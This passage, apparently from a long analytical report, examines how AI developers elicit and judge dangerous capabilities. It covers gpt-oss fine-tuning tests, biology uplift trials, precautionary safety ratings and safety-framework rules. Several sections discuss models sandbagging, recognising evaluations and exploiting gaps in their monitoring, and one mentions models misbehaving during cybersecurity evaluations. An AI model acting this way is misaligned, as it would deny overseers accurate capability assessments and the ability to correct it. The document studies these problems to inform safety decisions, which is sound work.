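OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either subject. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the model would not greatly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored about as well. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study and strengthened this argument.

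Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison was cautious in that respect, but they also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little to the one before.

The rest of the argument depends on how close o3 was to the High threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI before the release, describes o3 as close to it. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore asked OpenAI to check that test more thoroughly and to add training data that resembled it. OpenAI did both, and the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts.

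METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI said it had written down thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how far below the High thresholds it scored.

In the review, OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. METR and two other reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

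### When training does not raise the score

The flat cybersecurity result suggests that gpt-oss lacked the ability, but only if the training would have brought out an existing ability. The experiments with locked models help quantify this. If training recovers at least a share r of any hidden ability and does no harm otherwise, then a gain of g points means that the hidden ability was worth at most g/r points. OpenAI's additional cybersecurity methods gained at most 4 points, which puts the limit at 4.7 points if r is 85% and 11 points if r is 36%. If r is close to zero, as it was for reinforcement learning alone in Ryd and colleagues' maths runs, there is no useful limit.

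OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which failed by itself against a deliberately underperforming version of the same model, but there are good reasons not to apply that failure directly to OpenAI's test. A program can check the answers to capture-the-flag challenges, so training didn't need a weak grader, and gpt-oss already solved many of the easier ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also tried training on successful demonstrations, the method that got the deliberately underperforming models to show their abilities. A simple habit of underperforming is therefore unlikely to explain the flat score.

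Nobody knows what r is for a naturally hidden ability, but there are reasons to expect it to be lower than in the experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well before hiding the ability, so a little training may have been enough to restore it. A natural ability might need more. In a test with very small models, those that had learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that had learned it afterwards. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't.

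A locked model's weak performance is also convenient to study because, unlike most weak performance, it is known to be fixable with a prompt. Full recovery of a locked ability shows that fine-tuning can match the best prompt, but not how much a better harness would add or what longer training could teach.

The failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity runs suggest that a better harness might have helped. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later improved other models' performance by adding instructions against similar habits. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harnesses were simple and that software that divides work among several agents has done better elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' later harness search, a new harness helped gpt-oss-120b itself on one benchmark but hurt it on another.

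Training data was another limitation. The cybersecurity set covered code-breaking puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Reinforcement learning can't easily make up for this gap when a task is so hard that the model never completes it. A model that fails every attempt on a simulated network gets no reward for finishing it, whether it is underperforming on purpose or trying its best.

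OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology material from gpt-oss's initial training data and roughly halved several other biology sources. An attacker could put such documents back and continue that training, which would teach the model facts that no amount of practice could reveal. OpenAI did not test this. It did find that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that extra biology text might not help an attacker quickly, but the comparison involves only two models, which may have differed in other ways.

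The model card describes the biology tests as run under "maximum elicitation conditions". Wallace and colleagues say more cautiously that their elicitation may have fallen short of the maximum. Their result is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do with a few weeks of similar training in 2025, but weaker evidence about an attacker with a better harness, a larger collection of real attacks or the methods of a later year. Anyone who downloaded the weights can still try all three.

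## What novices get out of a model in biology studies

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who can train a model himself. Developers also worry about a much less skilled attacker who has no background in biology and asks a chatbot for help. He has to decide what to ask, what to show the model and whether to believe the reply, so his own skill is part of the elicitation. Latent capability therefore depends on the actor, and expert testers may reach a much higher score than he would with the same model.

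Uplift studies measure how much a model helps novices by comparing people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. Two such studies appeared in February 2026, both using models from 2025. On computer-based tests, models made novices several times more accurate, but the novices often scored below the models working alone. In a real laboratory, models made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

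### Scoring below one's own model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

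Novices averaged about 5% accuracy with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang, Knight and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

The models often did better without the novices.

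| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, a novice who pasted each question into the right model and copied its answer would have roughly doubled their score. The one clear exception, Humanity's Last Exam, is doubtful evidence that people add something to the model's answers, because a few participants found its questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The novices could also search the web, while the researchers gave the models only the question.

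Novices may have lost points by trusting the models too little. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the output, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who checks an answer without being able to judge the subject will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Refusals seem to have mattered little, since about 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

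Novices did no better with models on one benchmark, a long virology design problem, where they scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the problem was based on, so those without a model already had the most useful source.

Press comparisons can exaggerate how far novices using a model fall short of the model alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% on the virology test with 55% to 61% for "the latest models" alone. The novices had used older models, so part of that difference comes from a year of progress in AI.

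### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

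The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an objective for each task, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so participants who used them faced fewer barriers than ordinary users do.

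Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where the rates were 69% with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, which was statistically significant.

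Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was also ahead at 21 of them. This is less decisive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. A participant who gets far into a task counts as a success at every earlier step, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps.

### Why the result fits both no effect and a large one

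For the full core sequence, the risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the internet group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%.

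The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The estimated effect of access to AI is to multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside that interval. If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15%, which would mean AI lowered their success rate, to 52%.

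The analysis gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit. I give this less weight than I would the planned analysis, because Hong and colleagues chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. It is still reasonable evidence against a very large average effect. The 3.5-fold gain on computer-based tests falls outside the interval, though the two studies used different tasks with different starting rates.

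The result surprised many experts. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict its results, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without models and 27% would complete it with them. The trial does not rule out that ratio of 2.25. But a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 completions in the group with models, and there were four. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for novices than that they overestimated how much models help.

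### Poor questions and wrong answers

The participants used the models lightly by the standards of capability testing. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while AISI's small budget for a single hacking attempt is 2.5 million. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

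Heavier use would not necessarily have helped. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between success and either the tokens participants used or the images they uploaded. The estimates were imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the think-tank RAND published in November 2026, tried to measure how much bad advice mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reread the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task, molecular cloning, which starts with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

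Participants' notebooks suggest that lack of manual skill was not the main obstacle for those with models, although it looked that way in the original data. Of the 60 who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones but only 12 completed the task, which implied a 21% success rate for the manual part of the work. However, many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 were using wrong materials and another four the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, a rate of 41%, about twice the original figure.

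If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate probably overstates the models' benefit, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, and better advice would not have improved the others' manual skill. But it shows that a model's mistakes in one early decision could have hidden a substantial benefit.

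Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If so, a novice could get more from a newer model without learning anything about how to use it. The gap between skilled and unskilled users would then narrow on questions that a model can answer from text, though novices would benefit only if they believed the better answers. People who don't know the subject have little way of telling whether a model is right. Some novices in the computer-based study may have lost points by rejecting correct answers, and some in the laboratory study followed wrong advice.

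### Newer models, agents and skilled attackers

The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. By then, the leading developers had already replaced the models it describes. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial itself, according to lessons from one of its organisers that METR (2026) published. GPT-5 reached the participants with about two weeks left.

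A trial this long cannot fit between the end of a model's training and its release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year. Outside testers have much less time, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio received access to that model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The trial also cost $1.9 million, but the organiser considers that less of an obstacle than finding people able to run it.

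The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Testers would rely on the benchmarks for models released between trials. This seems the best use of a slow method, but it assumes that a given score always corresponds to the same amount of help for a novice. If newer models also require less skill from the user, two models with equal scores could give a novice different amounts of help. The organiser limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards later. It would not work for a model like gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI cannot recall.

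As of early December 2026, no group appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, tests agents on 100 routine tasks of interpreting raw experimental data. It does not test whether a novice working with an agent would produce usable data.

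Agents also change what the user has to do. In the 2025 trial, participants had to describe each problem to a chatbot and then act on its reply. An agent with access to a person's files could make the computer-based choices itself, including the one that 31 of the 60 participants got wrong, though the person would still have to do the manual work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with added tools or treating it as a worst case.

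The trial also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with a model. They can ask narrower questions, notice wrong answers and act on correct ones. They might gain more than novices because they can use the advice, or less because they need less of it. Testing this would be harder. METR's organiser points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work would need closer oversight.

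Even a novice attacker's chance of success could be higher or lower than the study's 5.2%. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and join the stages together. But the participants worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker can take longer and switch to a better model when one comes out.

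## How developers and regulators decide when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 three months before Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial. The trial wouldn't have resolved the uncertainty, because its results were consistent with both a large benefit to novices and no benefit. Developers now often release models that have worrying test results, without having shown whether the models have crossed a capability threshold.

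A developer that requires proof of danger keeps its ordinary safeguards until evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. One that requires proof that the danger is absent strengthens its safeguards unless evidence shows that the model is below the threshold.

The choice matters most when elicitation is weak. In the earlier example, where the model failed the test, the chance that it had the dangerous ability was still 29% if the test was weak and about 5% if it was thorough. A developer that strengthens its safeguards only when this chance is above 90% would do nothing in either case, while one with a 10% threshold would strengthen them only after the weak test.

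The two rules also create different incentives. Under proof of danger, a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards benefits from careless testing, because a model tested with a bad harness fails more tasks. Under proof of absence, the developer has a reason to elicit well, because careless testing leaves the safeguards in place. This incentive works only if whoever judges the evidence can tell a thorough test from a careless one.

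The best cut-off for adopting stronger safeguards depends on the stakes. If the safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H from a dangerous model, they are worth adopting on average when the probability of danger is above C/H. If the harm is fifty times the cost, the cut-off is 2%, and even the thorough test in the example doesn't get the probability that low. In the decisions below, developers used phrases such as "cannot rule out" instead of a number.

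### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model crossed the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold, or was treated as having crossed it, needed the company's ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against persistent misuse and against theft by most attackers other than states.

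According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card*, the tests on Opus 4 included questioning by experts, virology problems, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. That comparison shows progress but not where either model stands relative to the threshold.

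In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company wasn't claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards and concluded that it didn't need the next level. The company could relax the safeguards later if further tests were reassuring.

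In its announcement, Anthropic called this a proactive step and said its policy allowed a higher standard "than we are sure is needed". It later wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training. Under the 2025 policy, being unable to rule this out required Anthropic to act rather than merely allowing it to. A developer that describes such a step as voluntary leaves itself more room to decide differently next time.

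### OpenAI's precautionary ratings, July 2025 and February 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. (For gpt-oss, whose weights it published a few weeks later, OpenAI instead tried to show that the model was below High.)

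OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in that field. It again described the rating as a precaution. A firm conclusion would have been difficult, since GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon for hacking more than tripled when Lyptus Research gave it a larger token budget.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently that month. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar case about the dangers of misaligned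 goals, so Anthropic did much of what the threshold required without declaring that the model had crossed it.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. By July 2026, a model crossed it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic could then report with more confidence that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for those employees. It is easier to rule out that a model has crossed the higher threshold, but a model could do an entry-level researcher's job long before reaching it. The new policy partly covers this gap by treating sabotage by widely used AI systems as a separate danger, which a model can pose before it automates research.

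### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and this time it made a positive claim about what the model could do with the right tools and access. If OpenAI had required proof of danger from the start, internal work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days.

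Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to the model two days later. The rating did determine who could use which abilities. OpenAI restricted the full hacking capabilities to a small group and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. These restrictions are useful only while OpenAI controls the model, since someone with a stolen copy could fine-tune it to remove the refusals.

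### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic training help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, as it had with Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines CB-2 as a model's ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

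Anthropic's CB-1 rating is precautionary, but its CB-2 rating relies on a judgement that the model falls short of the threshold. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In February, a model crossed the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) if it could "significantly help threat actors" produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, two weeks before it published its findings on Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". By July, the model had to be able to replace a leading specialist, but the weapon only had to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19's.

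The newer definition thus requires the model to do more, but the weapon can be less harmful. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds close to the February wording, but it doesn't establish that the model would have crossed the February threshold, because significant help need not extend to weapons worse than COVID-19. The successive ratings are therefore hard to compare.

### What the written rules require of testers

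Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to maintain a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts both additional training compute and better algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

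If a model is below a threshold by a factor of six and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, a factor of 1.5 remains for everything else that might improve performance. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many elicitation techniques are each worth more than a factor of five. The old buffer could therefore have been too small even if Anthropic had measured it perfectly.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in version 2.0, released in October 2024. It explained that specific methods become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. Anthropic had also struggled to follow its own rules. In a review of the first year, it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several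 answers. Anthropic considered it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

Version 2.2 still had a detailed elicitation clause. Anthropic had to give its researchers enough resources that their results would indicate what a realistic attacker could achieve, and show that they still "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results". It had to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and at least fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. It also had to consider what attackers could gain from harnesses, further fine-tuning and expert prompts.

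Anthropic required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure those improvements. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it after deciding that such frequent deadlines were making its tests worse.

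Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, drops the elicitation clause and the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its testers may work as hard as before, but outsiders can no longer check their work against a written minimum.

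The table sets these rules beside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | Effort required in elicitation | Allowance for later improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | New assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months, plus informal forecasts |
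| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | "Significant effort", with no specific elicitation rule | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An approximation of what the expected attacker could get, using a model that rarely refuses and good harnesses | One round of elicitation counts as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Harnesses and other aids that people are likely to use with the model | Alert levels meant to give warning before the next round of tests |
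| EU code, 2025 | State-of-the-art methods that match likely misusers and the expected use | Safety margin that takes possible under-elicitation into account |

The EU code and Anthropic's version 2.2 tie elicitation effort to a particular attacker, which fits the definition of latent capability better than a fixed share of computing does. A tester might use 1% of a training budget, far more than a student could spend, and still leave out the harness that a criminal group would use. However, an outsider could check whether Anthropic had spent 1% much more easily than whether a test matched a realistic attacker, because the tester chooses both the attacker and the effort.

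### Who checks

The developer made the final decision in all of these cases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

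Anthropic commits to outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has withheld important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

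A safeguard can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced with its stronger safeguards in May 2025 did not cover these chats until April 2026. The public learned of the eleven-month gap because Anthropic disclosed it in the August report, which counts in favour of Risk Reports. However, the gap meant that the precautionary decision on Opus 4 had protected less than it appeared to.

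*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), an audit by SaferAI, scored the written commitments of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

Combining the companies' best commitments on analysing and evaluating risk would give a score of only 39%, the lowest such ceiling for any part of the audit. This part is the closest to deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

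These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company's practice may differ from its documents and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark also comes from industries with decades of experience, so low scores are expected in a young field. The audit was published in December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't reflect the 2026 rewrite.

Governments have begun to give these frameworks legal force. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines may discourage developers from making precise promises, such as using 1% of their compute for elicitation,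 because it would be clear if they broke them. A developer that promises only significant effort can almost always argue that it kept its promise.

### Models that recognise a test

The elicitation rules mostly address testers who don't try hard enough. A model could also deliberately underperform when it detects that it is being tested, a problem Anthropic discusses in its 2026 Risk Report. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company has seen models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, and that it thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe.

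Anthropic considers two broad reasons a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned goal, such as improving its chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct it to underperform on dangerous tasks. Testers may not solve the problem by trying harder. Ryd and colleagues' training recovered much less of a model's hidden ability when the model could tell training from real use.

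Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic by building them from real internal transcripts and realistic computer systems. It acknowledges that its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how well these changes work. It therefore also makes arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as one based on monitoring models after deployment.

Separate arguments that a model is safe provide less assurance if they could fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three such arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise every kind of check and behave deceptively during it, and this would defeat all three arguments, the chance that all three are wrong is at least 5%.

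Monitoring is only partly independent in this sense. Kumari reports that Anthropic also thinks models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, and such a model could exploit gaps in it. Monitoring also finds a dangerous ability only after somebody has started using it, which is too late to help developers decide whether to publish a model's weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 report divides its case for safety into several claims. One is that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment. Another is that the model has limited ability to complete long software tasks or to reason without writing its reasoning down. The second claim could support safety even if the first failed, but it relies on capability tests, so Anthropic considers whether sandbagging could distort them.

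Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company had recently disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, and in September it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after those disclosures. The rating thus rose because Anthropic trusted its evidence of safety less, as it should under a rule that requires developers to show that danger is absent.

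### For and against precautionary ratings

The best argument for precautionary ratings is that a developer can correct an unnecessary safeguard more easily than a missing one. Anthropic could have relaxed the restrictions on Opus 4 if later tests had been reassuring, but nobody can retrieve instructions that a model has already given to an attacker. A model's capability also tends to rise after release, as people find better harnesses and spend more on computing, so a model that tests just below a threshold may later cross it. Applying safeguards early gives a developer time to test and improve them before it badly needs them.

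The safeguards have drawbacks, however. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5 to 10% of employees to work on security and closely related tasks. Filters can also block legitimate biologists, and restrictions on hacking can keep useful tools from network defenders. If a developer gives every strong model the higher rating, people can no longer use the rating to identify the most dangerous models.

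In Hong and colleagues' trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, but the trial was too small to show whether the ratings from that period were false alarms. A developer could cite it as a reason to relax safeguards if it required proof of danger, or to keep them if it required proof that danger was absent.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also too vague to be a complete rule. No test can try every prompt, harness and training method, so a developer that took the phrase literally would have to treat almost any capable model as having crossed every threshold. In practice, the developer decides how much doubt to accept, and it can accept more where safeguards would be burdensome. Anthropic was more cautious about CB-1, for which it already had safeguards, than about CB-2. This difference could reflect the burden of adding safeguards, or simply that CB-2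 requires much greater ability.

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 policy object most to the discretion it leaves the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document is designed above all for flexibility. Anthropic replies that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It now commits to delaying development mainly when it has a significant lead or its competitors also have strong safety measures, though it may still pause at other times.

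GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the policy, with reservations, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. This argument is fair when applied to the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic never fully established. It is weaker when applied to the removal of the elicitation clause, because Anthropic could have kept a minimum standard for its tests without promising to pause.

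Anthropic itself recommends that third parties, rather than developers, eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough, preferably under national regulation that countries harmonise.

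## Proposals for acting on an uncertain gap

A third party judging a developer's case for safety still wouldn't know how far the model's measured score falls below its latent capability, so it would need a rule for how much unseen ability to assume. Some researchers propose allowing for the gap in advance by requiring scores to stay well below a capability threshold. Others propose narrowing it by trying harder than an attacker could to draw out the model's abilities, or by retesting as methods improve.

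### Leaving a safety margin

In its example protocol, METR gets from a test score to a decision in four steps:

1. The developer chooses the probability of catastrophe that it will accept. METR's example is less than 1% over a company's lifetime, which may leave less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale.
2. It estimates how likely a model with a given score would be to cause a catastrophe. Together with the first step, this sets the threshold.
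3. It tests the model and raises the measured score to allow for what further elicitation or training could add.
4. It compares the adjusted score with the threshold and chooses its safeguards.

The third step creates a safety margin, whose size depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers mainly has to allow for improvements that could arrive before the next test. One that publishes the weights also has to allow for fine-tuning that outsiders might do later.

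A margin can cover methods nobody has invented yet. The developer can also set it before any results come in, which leaves less room for wishful interpretation. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. I think these comparisons are the most useful part, because enough of them would show how often margins of a given size fail.

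Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. METR offered its GPT-4 experiment as a rough guide, in which its own improvements to the agent added 8 points. An 8-point margin would have been far too small for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where two settings added 37 points. But with a threshold of 80%, a 37-point margin would flag every model that scored above 43%, including many that could never reach 80%.

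A margin also gives little protection if the score doesn't reflect the dangerous ability. METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level below. It averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get L, and converts L into a horizon of 4^L/60 hours. One of METR's illustrative models never completes a week-long task and has a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another completes 20% of month-long tasks but has a horizon of only 2.8 hours, because it fails many short ones. If the threshold were 10 hours and the margin required a horizon below 5 hours, the second model would pass despite sometimes completing month-long tasks.

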